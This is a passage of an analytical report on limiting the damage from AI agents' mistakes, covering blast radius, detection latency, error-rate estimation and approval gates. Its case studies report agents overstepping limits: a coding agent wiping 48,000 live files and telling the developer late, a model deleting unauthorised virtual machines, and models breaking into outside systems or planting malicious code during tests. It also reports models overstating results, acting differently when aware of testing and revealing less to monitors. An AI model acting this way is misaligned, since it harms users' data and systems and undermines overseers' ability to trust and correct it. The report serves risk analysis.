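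An agent still has the data it read before its credential expired. Parkinson and colleagues therefore propose that once an agent has had two of three risky kinds of access in a session (private data, text from strangers, and a way to send or change things), the system refuse the third, even if the earlier permissions have expired. They would also show the agent a penalty for each extra permission, so that it can choose a less powerful tool. In tests they cite, 6 of 11 models picked a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30% of cases. Nobody has yet tried their design in practice.

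Releasing a new version to a small share of the work first takes longer, and the first stage has to last longer than a mistake takes to surface. Suppose the firm with fifty uncapped refund agents updates one copy, waits two hours, and then updates the rest. If a fault takes six hours to surface, the firm can lose up to 2 × $6,000 + 4 × $300,000 = $1.212 million. Waiting six hours would have limited the loss to $36,000. Even a long first stage can miss rare errors. One copy pays 180 refunds in six hours, so an error that affects one refund in 10,000 has less than a 2% chance of appearing.

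### 48,000 files in 103 seconds

Separate test and production systems let an agent make mistakes where they do little harm, but keeping the two systems alike takes work. The separation fails if any path leads from one to the other. In September 2026, a developer reported such a failure with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* says that the agent had completed most of its other tasks and was rebuilding a test environment.

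*«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) gives more detail from the developer's account. The developer had asked for an update to a copy of the project. The existing script could not do this, so the agent wrote its own to delete the old copy first. That copy contained 614 junctions, links that look like ordinary Windows folders but lead elsewhere on the disk. The script followed them into the live project. It logged 55,550 deletions, of which 7,332 were from the old copy and 48,218, by the developer's count, were live files. The deletions damaged the project's local version history, and there was no current copy in a remote repository. The agent did not tell the developer that it had broken something until the script had finished.

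All of this comes from a Reddit post that has since disappeared, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, and Antipov found no independent confirmation of the losses.

If the account is right, the script deleted about 470 live files a second. If an alarm had taken half a minute to reach the developer, about 14,000 live files would already have been deleted. A cap on tool calls wouldn't have helped, because running the script took only one. A cap on deletions, set at the 7,332 files deleted from the old copy, would have limited the loss of live files to that number at most. Confining the script to the old copy's folder would have protected every live file, provided the barrier checked where each link led. Claude Code has a sandbox that restricts file access, but Antipov notes that on Windows it works only with WSL2, an add-on for running Linux.

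### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost over $460 million on 1 August 2012 through faulty trading software. The software acted without human approval and much faster than people could follow, though it was not AI. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated, and *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives a far better record of the failure than exists for most agent failures.

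Knight had been installing new code on eight servers. A technician missed one, and nobody checked the work. The eighth server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the setting meant to switch on the new code switched on the old function there instead. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter that stopped this function when an order was complete, without testing the function again, so it kept sending orders to the market. From 212 customer orders it produced over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, losing an average of roughly $10 million a minute.

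Between about 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that named the fault. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account and knew almost at once that something was unusual, but they had no procedure for disconnecting the system. While they searched for the cause, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function on those as well.

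The account had a position limit of $2 million, but nothing stopped orders automatically when the account passed it. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion. At the average pace, the account would have passed the limit in less than a second. Knight eventually lost about 7% of the value of those positions, and the same percentage loss on $2 million would have been $140,000. A real stop would have been slower, and some orders already sent would still have gone through, but a stop one minute late would have held the loss to around $10 million.

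Knight had released the code in stages, on a few servers a day from 27 July. But the orders that triggered the fault did not begin until a new trading programme started on 1 August, so the earlier stages could not expose it.

The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could also have prevented the loss, so the case does not show that limits matter more than avoiding errors. A double-check takes little effort, but it only guards against installation errors. In October 2011 Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million because a trading desk went on using test data after a weekend exercise. Knight fixed that particular system, and the SEC criticised it for not asking whether it could stop erroneous orders from any source. An automatic limit on the whole firm's exposure would have applied to both errors without anyone having to foresee either. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight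 had agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges.

### Small reach, large harm

Knight's $460 million loss does not include what other people lost. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading. Some investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and others got better ones. A cap on the operator's own losses does not account for these effects.

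An action with a small blast radius can still seriously harm the person it affects. An agent that cancels the wrong hospital appointment affects one patient, who may miss an operation. A cap of ten cancellations a day limits the number of mistakes but does not make any one of them acceptable. For actions like this, the operator has to consider the worst outcome for a single person and may need to require approval even when the agent can affect only one person at a time.

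Tight limits also stop useful work. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that tests of restricted access should count attacks prevented, wrongful refusals, delays and the burden on users. Noyan also tried fixed rules against dangerous combinations of permissions that didn't use the model's predictions. In three departments, the rules removed 11.5–13.6% of the exposure but blocked 6–31% of legitimate tasks.

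Whether such a restriction is worth having depends partly on how often the agent would make a serious mistake without it. If the restriction wrongly holds up 21 tasks in 100, and each takes $5 of staff time to sort out, it costs an average of $1.05 per task. If each serious mistake it prevents would have cost $1,000, the restriction pays for itself only if such mistakes would occur more than about once in 950 tasks. If each would have cost $1 million, the break-even rate is about once in 950,000 tasks.

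## Measuring how long a mistake goes unnoticed

Tight limits matter less if somebody soon notices a mistake and can stop the agent. Suppose that on a Monday an agent changes a supplier's bank details to the wrong account. On Thursday the supplier emails to ask why it has not been paid. A clerk reads the email on Friday, but only the finance manager can block payments, and she hears about it the following Monday. The detection latency is seven days: three until a signal exists, one until a person sees it, and three until the news reaches someone who can act.

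Each wait needs a different remedy. Automatically messaging the supplier whenever its bank details change would create a signal within minutes. Letting the clerk block payments would remove the last three days of waiting, which no monitoring software could do.

O'Reilly's *Using Incident Metrics to Improve SRE at Scale*, a book chapter about Microsoft's cloud service Azure, similarly divides an outage into the time to detect the problem, engage the right engineer and fix it. Detection latency covers the first two. Azure measured from when customers first felt the effect, which would leave out the days a wrong bank account sits in the records before any payment goes to it. Detection took ten times as long when customers, rather than monitoring, found the outage.

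A fault can produce warnings long before anyone understands or acts on them. Knight Capital's system emailed staff about its fault an hour and a half before the losses began. Wu describes a nine-hour outage of an assistant's message gateway in which a quiet-hours filter blocked the alerts, another program logged a warning without sending an alert, and a restart script reported success without checking. On another occasion, an alert arrived two days in a row but gave only a generic error code. The cause was a used-up free quota, but each program that passed the error along had dropped part of the explanation.

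### Failures that pass every check

*FailureAtlas* (2026) contrasts loud failures, such as crashes and error codes, with silent failures, in which a service returns a success code and passes its health checks but gets the task wrong. Language models make silent failures harder to spot because they can turn almost any input, including an error message, into fluent text.

Wu calls this "fail-plausible" and describes one case. Every night the assistant searched about 290 notes for common themes. A malformed character cut one request short, and the server returned an error. The program that called the model wrote its error messages to the same channel as its results, so the system stored the errors as findings. The model then looked for patterns in these findings and wrote an analysis of a nonexistent crisis at the AI company Hugging Face. The analysis reached the user in a routine digest. Sending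 error messages to a separate channel would have prevented this.

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tested whether agents notice such problems themselves. Six models worked through 24 simulated tasks, such as booking travel and trading shares. The test software planted one fault in each run, except for a set of fault-free runs. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs when a tool returned an explicit error, and in 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number off by 20% to 60%.

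They also reported a problem in 26.8% of the fault-free runs in which the tool call had succeeded. If they would have complained that often anyway, they noticed only about 44% of the wrong values. Telling two of the models to check every result made no measurable difference. The best current agents may do better, because none of the six models was a leading one by late 2026 and faults that an agent noticed but didn't mention were counted as missed. *AgentCheck* (2026) found a similar gap with five other agent set-ups, which on average passed 8.6 to 10 out of ten tests with failing tools but only 4.2 to 5.2 out of ten with bad data. An operator therefore can't assume the agent will catch what the monitoring misses, since both respond mainly to error messages.

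### Three studies of detection times

Wu's study followed one personal assistant that ran about 40 scheduled jobs, with 4,286 automated tests and 827 further checks. Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents that had gone unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. A person reading the output found about 70% of them, for example by noticing that a digest looked thin. Wu then reviewed 15 incidents and found that the checks in place at the time could not have prevented any of them, though in two cases they would have given a partial warning. In 12 cases, nobody had thought to check what had failed. Checks added afterwards would at least partly prevent 13 of the 15 from recurring.

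The zero out of 15 is less striking because Wu included only incidents in which every automatic indicator had stayed normal, which excluded any failure that the checks had caught in time. The study also covers a single system, and the system's owner classified the incidents with the help of an AI model. It still shows that a failure can last for weeks while thousands of tests pass.

*Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) covers 150 incidents in systems with at least two AI components, 97 from the public records of open-source projects and 53 from companies' anonymised reports. In 51% of the incidents, the system kept producing wrong output that passed its health checks. These silent failures took 4.2 days on average to detect (the figure used earlier for undo windows), compared with 12 minutes for crashes. In one case, a scheduled job changed how a search system indexed its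 documents, and a model wrote fluent answers from irrelevant documents for nine days until a user complained.

The study gives only means, which a few very slow cases can dominate, as in the undo-window example. In *Incident Metrics in SRE*, Davidovič used simulations to show that mean recovery times are a poor basis for decisions. An operator learns more from the individual times, or from the time it takes staff to find 90% of mistakes.

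Paul and Nandy also planted 23 kinds of fault in a test system with six components, running each 100 times with and without each safeguard. Quality checks between components caught 73% of silent failures. Checks on whether a value made sense caught 81% of the errors that had passed format checks. Cutting off a component after five failures in 30 seconds reduced the average spread of a fault from 3.8 components to 0.4. Giving each component its own resources reduced the share of requests affected from 78% to 28%. Recovery took an average of 8.4 minutes with three or more safeguards and 28.7 minutes with basic monitoring.

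Since even the slower systems recovered within half an hour, the test did not reproduce failures that stay hidden for days. The faults also came from the list of failures the safeguards were meant to address, so 73% is probably too optimistic for faults that nobody foresaw. If quality checks caught 73% of silent failures at once and the rest still took 4.2 days to detect, the mean detection time would fall to 1.1 days, but the longest detection times would not change.

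Wu and Paul and Nandy mostly describe failures inside technical systems, whereas Bajaj drew on court documents, regulatory filings, company reports and the press. Bajaj's data set has 36 real incidents, 19 of them silent, and 14 invented ones that fill gaps in the categories.

| Kind of failure | Real cases | Silent | Median time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure, such as overloaded servers | 4 | 0 | 2 hours |
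| Integration of the model with other software | 10 | 4 | 2 days |
| Safety and compliance, such as leaked personal data | 13 | 8 | 3 days |
| Model drift, when a model's behaviour changes unannounced | 4 | 2 | 5 days |
| Evaluation, when the measurements themselves are wrong | 5 | 5 | 30 days |

The order is plausible, but medians of four or five cases are unreliable, and some of the labels conflict with the times. Bajaj defines a silent failure as one discovered weeks or months later. Eight of the 13 safety and compliance cases have that label, so the group's median should be at least a few weeks, but it is three days. The abstract also calls operational failures entirely silent, while the body calls them delayed and evaluation failures silent.

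### How far these figures apply to agents' actions

Many of these failures were faults in the surrounding software, not wrong actions by an agent. Wu's 60-day case was a failing backup, and Bajaj's sources include the inquiry into Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system. Such a fault can still make an agent act wrongly. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a bug in its coding agent's harness that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning, so the agent kept working with less and less memory of why it had chosen its actions. The bug got through human and automated reviews, several kinds of test and internal use. Anthropic released it on 26 March 2026 and fixed it on 10 April, after user reports led to an investigation. Willison (2025) quotes an earlier Anthropic notice about a bug that had lowered the quality of some of its model's answers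 for almost a month.

The 13-hour case in Wu's study began with an agent's own action. When saving some notes, the agent inadvertently used a filename that the system reserved for control messages. From then on, the model answered every message with a code that the gateway removed, so the user received nothing. Anyone could have undone the edit in seconds, so a rule based on reversibility alone would probably have allowed it.

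*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) found 170 silent failures, which the tests did not catch, in 1,030 agent runs on security-related programming tasks. It did not measure how long these failures would have gone unnoticed.

A detection time measured on software bugs may be far too short for an isolated wrong action, because a bug that affects many people has many chances to be noticed. Suppose each affected customer has a 1% chance of complaining on any given day. A bug that affects 300 customers then has a 95% chance of drawing a complaint on the first day, while a mistake that affects one customer goes unnoticed for 100 days on average. A small blast radius can therefore lengthen detection latency. But someone whose flight an agent has cancelled may complain within minutes. An operator who applies the 4.2-day figure to a particular tool could therefore overestimate or underestimate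 its detection latency.

### Estimating latency before deployment

Planting mistakes on purpose gives an operator figures for its own agent and staff. Software teams have long used this method, and *Facing the Facts* (2008) describes seeding programs with known defects to measure how many a review finds. For an agent, the procedure has four steps:

1. Plant known mistakes, such as wrong amounts, wrong recipients and missing records, in a realistic test copy. Include plausible wrong values as well as explicit errors.
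2. For each mistake, record when it begins, when a signal appears, when a person sees the signal and when someone able to act learns of it.
3. Reconcile the agent's records with a source that the agent cannot change, such as a bank statement or the email provider's log.
4. Set off every alarm deliberately and confirm that the message reaches the person on duty.

The people and programs that look for mistakes must not know where the mistakes are. In *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), a benchmark for fault detectors, the test software lists the planted faults in a separate record that the detector is never given.

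The estimate must also include the mistakes that nobody finds. Suppose a firm plants 20 wrong invoices and waits a week. Staff find 14 of them, after 1.5 days on average, and miss six. Ignoring those six would give a latency of 1.5 days. If detection times follow an exponential distribution, a better estimate is the total time that all 20 went undetected, divided by the number found:

(14 × 1.5 + 6 × 7) ÷ 14 = 4.5 days

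Small tests can also miss mistakes that take a long time to notice. Even if staff find all 30 planted mistakes within a day, as many as one in ten mistakes of the same kind could take longer (at 95% confidence).

Reconciliation finds mistakes that nobody planted, and two separate searches can show roughly how many remain. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), a paper on computer-checked mathematics, gives a formula that ecologists use to estimate animal populations and software engineers use to estimate remaining defects:

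estimated total = (n₁ + 1) × (n₂ + 1) ÷ (m + 1) − 1

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of mistakes found by each search, and m is the number found by both. If staff find 24 mistakes, reconciliation finds 19 and nine appear on both lists, the estimated total is 25 × 20 ÷ 10 − 1 = 49. The two lists contain 34 different mistakes, so about 15 remain unfound. The estimate assumes that a mistake missed by one search is no more likely to be missed by the other. If both searches tend to miss payments to plausible but wrong suppliers, the real total is higher.

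Alarms need testing because a broken alarm is silent, just as a working one is when nothing is wrong. Wu found 67 checks that had run no code for months and so always passed. Wu discovered them only after breaking a rule on purpose and seeing that a new check didn't react. In the backup case, the operating system had blocked the diagnostic tools as well as the backup, and the assistant's software recorded their empty output as normal. Larger organisations have similar problems. Microsoft's *Intelligent monitoring*, based on a year of incidents in its cloud services, lists missing signals and faulty monitors among six main reasons why monitoring missed incidents.

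An operator can keep testing after launch by sending artificial requests through the live system. Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a guide to setting alarms on reliability targets, warns that such requests cover only a small part of what real users do. Artificial requests that succeed can also hide the failure of real ones from the monitoring.

### The failures that nobody has found

Incident studies understate latency because they omit failures that no one has noticed yet. Wu acknowledges this, and *FailureAtlas* predicts that issue trackers and post-mortems under-represent silent failures because most organisations have no way to notice them.

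A short study can greatly underestimate how long mistakes go unnoticed. Suppose mistakes happen at a steady rate, and the time people take to find one is exponentially distributed with an average of 42 days. In an eight-week study, only 45% of the mistakes made during those weeks would be found before the study ended. Their average latency would be about 15 days, roughly a third of the true figure. A longer study would reduce the error but would still leave out mistakes that nobody ever finds.

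Planted mistakes avoid this problem because the operator knows about all of them, but they only include kinds that somebody has thought of. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) uses the share of users' encounters that involve a defect seen only once to estimate how much the unknown kinds matter. If eight encounters in a sample of 100 each involved a defect that appeared nowhere else in the sample, the chance that the next encounter involves an undiscovered defect is about 8%. The method did well on artificial data, but it depends on somebody recognising each defect they encounter, which is difficult when failures are silent.

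An operator who measures how long real or planted mistakes take to be discovered is therefore most likely to miss the ones that take longest. This weakens the argument that operators can judge reversibility, blast radius and detection latency in advance more reliably than they can judge the error rate.

### What faster detection costs

A more sensitive alarm reacts sooner but also gives more false alarms. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, set out the mathematics for a monitor that takes repeated readings, such as the average refund each hour, and looks for a lasting change. One standard method gives each reading a score for how much better it fits faulty behaviour than normal behaviour. It keeps a running total that never falls below zero and sounds an alarm when the total passes a threshold. When false alarms are rare, the shortest possible average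 delay for any method is approximately

delay in readings = ln(1 ÷ false-alarm rate) ÷ D

where D measures how different faulty readings are from normal ones. If the readings follow a normal distribution and a fault moves their average by k standard deviations, D is k² ÷ 2.

| Size of the change | One false alarm per 1,000 readings | One per 10,000 readings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 14 readings | 18 readings |
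| 0.1 standard deviations | 1,382 readings | 1,842 readings |

Reducing false alarms tenfold makes detection a third slower, but a change a tenth as large takes a hundred times as long to detect. With hourly readings and one false alarm per 1,000 readings, the larger change takes 14 hours to detect and the smaller one takes 58 days. *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (2025) proves a similar bound for monitoring over a fixed period. Neither result helps with a single wrong payment, because it leaves no lasting change in the readings and can only be found by checking the payment itself.

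A poorly chosen alarm threshold can overwhelm the people on duty with alerts. Google gives the example of a service that is allowed to fail on 0.1% of requests over 30 days. An alarm that sounds whenever the failure rate reaches 0.1% over ten minutes could go off 144 times a day while the service still met its target. Low-traffic services, including many agents, are especially hard to monitor this way. At ten requests an hour, one harmless failure raises the hourly failure rate to 10%.

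Reading the output takes staff time. Wu set aside 30 minutes a week to look at the assistant's messages as a user would, and this kept finding more than the automatic checks did. Sampling works best for mistakes that recur. If a reviewer reads a random 5% of an agent's actions every day and recognises every mistake, an error that happens 20 times a day has a 64% chance of being in the first day's sample, while an error that happens only once has a 5% chance of ever being sampled.

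The computing overhead is usually small by comparison. In Paul and Nandy's test system, quality checks added a median of 120 milliseconds per request, and giving each component separate resources raised peak memory use by 18%. Paul and Nandy do not report how often the checks stopped correct output, which could do more harm than the delay. Where speed matters, they suggest running the checks in the background, where they can raise an alert without delaying the output. Background checks are good enough when somebody can correct the output later, as with a price list, but not when the output is an irreversible payment.

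## Estimating the error rate, and when it decides

Once an operator lets an agent make irreversible payments without a check, the only protection left is the agent's low error rate. Suppose a firm's agent makes 5,000 payments a year of about £2,000 each, and the firm cannot recover money sent to the wrong account. If one payment in 1,000 goes wrong, the firm loses £10,000 a year. If one in 10,000 does, it loses £1,000. A cap on each payment would not help, since any cap below £2,000 would stop the firm from paying its suppliers.

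The error rate matters just as much for work that anyone can undo. Suppose an agent saves a clerk one minute on every record it tidies, but the clerk needs ten minutes to redo a wrong one. The agent is worth having only if it gets fewer than one record in ten wrong. Any two agents considered for this job would have the same reversibility, blast radius and detection latency, so the firm could not use those three axes to choose between them.

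### A million tool calls

Even a low error rate produces losses if an agent acts often enough. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API, through which other companies' software uses its models, and had its model Claude classify each one. Claude classified 0.8% of the calls as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. It classified 73% as having a human in the loop in some way, and 80% as coming from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions.

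The sample contains about 8,000 irreversible calls. If one call in 1,000 is wrong, at the same rate for reversible and irreversible calls, there are about eight irreversible mistakes and 990 that somebody can undo. At $5 of staff time each, the reversible mistakes cost about $5,000. The eight irreversible ones cost more than that only if they average over $620 each. A lost payment might cost that much, but a clumsy email probably would not. If only one call in 100,000 is wrong, there is an 8% chance that the sample contains any irreversible mistakes.

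Anthropic does not report how many of the irreversible calls had a person involved, so the safeguards may not cover the calls that need them most. If the share was the same as for all calls, about 2,200 irreversible calls ran without a person involved. The number could be higher, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Human involvement was also less common in complex work, at 67% of calls on the most complex tasks compared with 87% on the simplest.

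In Claude Code, new users let the agent run without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users who had completed 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns instead of 5%, so they were still watching, but they couldn't interrupt in time to stop an action that takes effect instantly and can't be undone.

The study covers one provider's customers, and nearly half the calls came from software engineering. Privacy rules kept Anthropic from inspecting the underlying data, and it could not tell real actions from tests. A small classification error would also greatly change the count of irreversible calls. If Claude wrongly labelled one call in 100 as reversible, the true count would be about 18,000.

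Anthropic also could see only individual calls, not the sessions they belonged to. A long coding session with hundreds of small edits counts hundreds of times, so 0.8% of calls may correspond to a much larger share of sessions. If each session had 100 calls and irreversible calls occurred at random, about 55% of sessions would include at least one.

### How many clean trials it takes

The one-in-a-thousand error rate above is an assumption, and replacing it with a measurement takes a lot of work. If an agent errs with probability p on each trial, independently of the others, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. An agent with a clean record could still have any error rate that makes such a record reasonably likely. The usual cut-off is 5%:

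(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ ln 20 ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 1,000 trials without an error, an operator can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.3%. Showing with the same confidence that it is below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials without an error, or about 474,000 with one. An agent that makes 200 payments a day would need about four years to reach 300,000. The firm would almost certainly have changed the model by then, and would have to start the count again.

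Whether an operator needs that much evidence depends on the size of the loss. Suppose a person can check each action at a cost of c and always catches a mistake, and an unchecked mistake loses U for good. The check costs more than it saves if p is below c ÷ U. To show that p is that low, the operator needs about 3 × U ÷ c clean trials. For a check that costs £1:

| Loss from one mistake | Error rate below which checking costs more than it saves | Clean trials needed to show it |
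|---|---|---|
| £20 | 1 in 20 | 60 |
| £2,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 6,000 |
| £200,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 600,000 |

The firm that makes 5,000 payments a year of £2,000 could collect its 6,000 trials in about 14 months by checking every payment, then use the record to decide whether to stop checking. A firm that makes a few £200,000 transfers a week could never collect enough trials. So an operator can use the measured error rate to decide whether to keep checking actions with small irreversible losses, but has to decide about those with large losses before anyone knows the rate. This supports the strong form of the claim only for actions whose worst loss is large compared with the cost of a check.

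### Errors that share a cause

Trials in a test copy are much cheaper than live payments, and an agent can run thousands overnight. But the 3 ÷ n bound holds only if the trials are independent and resemble the live work. Suppose 300,000 trials consist of 300 tasks run 1,000 times each. If the agent gets the same result every time it repeats a task, the operator has only 300 independent trials, and the bound is 1% instead of one in 100,000.

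Errors can cluster like this in practice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during hacking tests. The same partner built all four tests and told the model it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious, which gives a rate of about one in 120 million. But an earlier search of some 141,000 transcripts in which the model might have had internet access had found three of the four cases, or one in 47,000. An operator whose agent works under those conditions would greatly underestimate the error rate by using the average over all transcripts.

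A single model can also behave very differently in two similar tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, describes very hard hacking challenges in which OpenAI planted a way to cheat by attacking the surrounding test system. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mounted a substantial attack on that system in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, while Astra did so in none. The UK AI Security Institute then put Astra in simulated hacking challenges where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra went beyond the challenge in 60 of 499 runs, for example by trying to slip malicious code into somebody else's open-source project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it went beyond the challenge in 2 of 500 runs.

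Astra's measured rate was zero, 12% or 0.4%, depending on the set-up and the wording of the instructions. OpenAI warns that a rate of zero in one of its tests does not show that the model will respect every boundary elsewhere.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested. In the post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the LessWrong user cheema notes that in 43% of Anthropic's automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, signs inside the model linked this awareness to a choice it made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Cheema also notes that Anthropic does not report whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, so nobody can correct the measured error rates for it.

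### What reliability tests measure

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models ran 165 general research tasks and 26 customer-service tasks five times each. Newer models were much more accurate than older ones, but only slightly more reliable overall, as measured by a score that combines consistency, robustness and predictability.

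The study scores an agent's consistency on a task as (2s − 1)², where s is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails, since an operator can plan around both. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores only 0.36. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

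Predictability concerns whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results. An agent that could tell its likely failures from its likely successes could ask for help only when it needed to, which would lower the error rate of the actions it takes alone. Recent models generally got better at this in customer service but not in the research tasks.

The study scores safety separately, as

1 − (chance of breaking a rule × average severity when a rule is broken)

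This is the expected loss formula again, with severity set at 0.25 for a mild violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a severe one. A model that commits mild violations in 8% of tasks and another that commits severe ones in 2% both score 0.98. Measured in real money, the second model's losses could easily be a thousand times larger. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall reliability score so that good results elsewhere cannot mask a rare catastrophe, but their severity scale still compresses the differences that matter most for the strong form.

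The newest models broke the customer-service rules much less often, and most of their violations were mild or moderate. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common kind. But five runs of 26 tasks make only 130 trials, so even zero violations would show only that the violation rate was below about 2.3%, or below 11% if every run of a task gave the same result. In addition, the language model that judged the violations makes errors.

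### Whether better models do less damage

OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplaces with email, messaging and sales software, where unclear instructions and similar-looking records made mistakes easy. It ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy (instructions on when the agent must stop and ask the user).

| Unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | Sol with policy | GPT-6 Astra | Astra with policy |
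|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Private data sent out | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised outside message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The newer model made far fewer mistakes of every kind in the table. But for transactions and destructive actions, giving the old model the confirmation policy helped about as much as replacing it with the newer one. Within a generation, the more capable model is not always safer. GPT-5.6 Terra, a cheaper version of Sol, had an overall error rate of 13.5% without the policy.

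OpenAI designed these tasks to provoke mistakes, so the rates should be lower in ordinary use. To get closer to real work, it had each model use simulated tools to redo the final turn of 54,218 tasks that its staff had given its coding agent. A monitor flagged actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Sol received 73 of these serious flags (0.135%) and Astra 34 (0.063%). The difference in minor flags, often for overstating results, was proportionally smaller, at 19.5% of tasks for Sol and 13.6% for Astra. Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often than Sol.

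Flags may have dropped partly because the monitor caught less. It relied on each model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning revealed less about its misbehaviour. OpenAI expects highly destructive actions to be visible from the actions alone, so this doubt applies more to subtle violations. Awareness of the test does not seem to explain the drop. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags when OpenAI left out all tasks in which either model's reasoning mentioned being tested, though a model may recognise a test without writing it down.

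The previous upgrade, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, had instead made seriously objectionable actions more frequent, both in simulation and in monitored internal use, according to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6. In one case, a user authorised the deletion of three virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on a server. Sol could not find them, so it picked three others without asking and stopped the programs running on them. It later acknowledged that somebody's unsaved work might be lost. OpenAI suspects that Sol did more damage partly because it was more persistent, a trait that also helps agents finish long tasks.

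*The Agentic Blast Radius* (2026), a blog post about deletions by Sol, puts the increase at about sixfold, from 0.003% to 0.019%. The Astra card's figure for the same model, 0.135%, is about seven times the 0.019%, but it comes from different tasks and covers more kinds of misbehaviour. An operator should therefore compare models only within one test, and not treat either percentage as the model's error rate.

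Anthropic's models improved much more on one test than on another. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives a total failure rate of 0.8% for that model and 25.0% for the older Claude Opus 4.5. For a second test, Anthropic chose transcripts that contained a destructive action, rewound them and let a model continue. Opus 4.6 did something destructive in 40–48% of cases and Mythos Preview in 18–25%.

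Newer models usually do less damage, but an operator cannot assume that any particular upgrade will. The results are also weak evidence against the strong form, which would gain support if error rates for different actions stayed within a factor of about ten. Without the confirmation policy, Sol's rates ran from 0.4% for circumventing restrictions to 38.0% for unauthorised transactions, a factor of 95. Those are rates per task in tests built to provoke mistakes, so the range may be narrower in ordinary use, and losses may still vary more than error rates do.

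### When average performance is enough

In *Low stakes alignment* (2021), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and care only about the system's average performance over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. An agent that sorts support tickets might qualify if a misrouted ticket wastes a few minutes and somebody notices it the same day.

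Christiano wanted to separate the problem of choosing a good training objective from that of preventing rare disasters. In a low-stakes setting, developers do not have to foresee every difficult case, because they can train the system on the decisions that come up. When the work changes, the system does badly for a while and then adapts. This adjustment does little harm because each bad decision has only minor consequences.

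The formal goal is to keep the total shortfall over T decisions, compared with a system that always acts as people want, within a constant multiple of

ρ × k × √T

Here ρ is the most one decision can lose, and k is the delay, counted in decisions, before the system can learn from a decision. Suppose ρ is £5, k is 100 and the constant in the bound is 1. After 10,000 decisions the bound is £50,000, or £5 per decision, which is no better than the worst case. After a million decisions it is 50p per decision, and after 100 million it is 5p. If a single decision could lose £50,000, the bound after a million decisions would still be £5,000 per decision.

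Reversibility and blast radius largely determine ρ, and detection latency is part of k. If an agent makes 1,000 decisions a day and its mistakes take 4.2 days to surface, k is at least 4,200, however quickly the operator retrains. The operator can therefore use the three axes to tell whether a setting is low-stakes. If it is, the operator can let the agent run and judge the agent by its error rate and the average harm per error.

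The argument has weak points. The mathematics behind the bound covers only simple learning problems, and Christiano expects neural networks to behave similarly but cannot prove it. Most operators cannot retrain a model, though they can correct its instructions or switch to another one. Neither remedy helps with mistakes that nobody notices, because the system never learns from them. And a decision that is low-stakes for one agent stops being so if fifty copies of the agent can all get it wrong on the same afternoon.

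Christiano also warns that low-stakes decisions can add up to something dangerous. He imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps. AI systems could still do great harm if people did not understand what the steps were leading to. On a smaller scale, an agent might grant slightly more access than each task needs. It may never make a mistake worth reporting, but after a year half the company could have access to payroll data.

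## Choosing who or what approves each action

An operator could try to stop that slow spread of payroll access by having someone approve every grant. But every approval check misses some mistakes, and most have drawbacks even when the agent has made no mistakes.

| Gate | What it changes | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow and log | Detection latency | Time to read the log | Nobody reads it, or the loss is already final |
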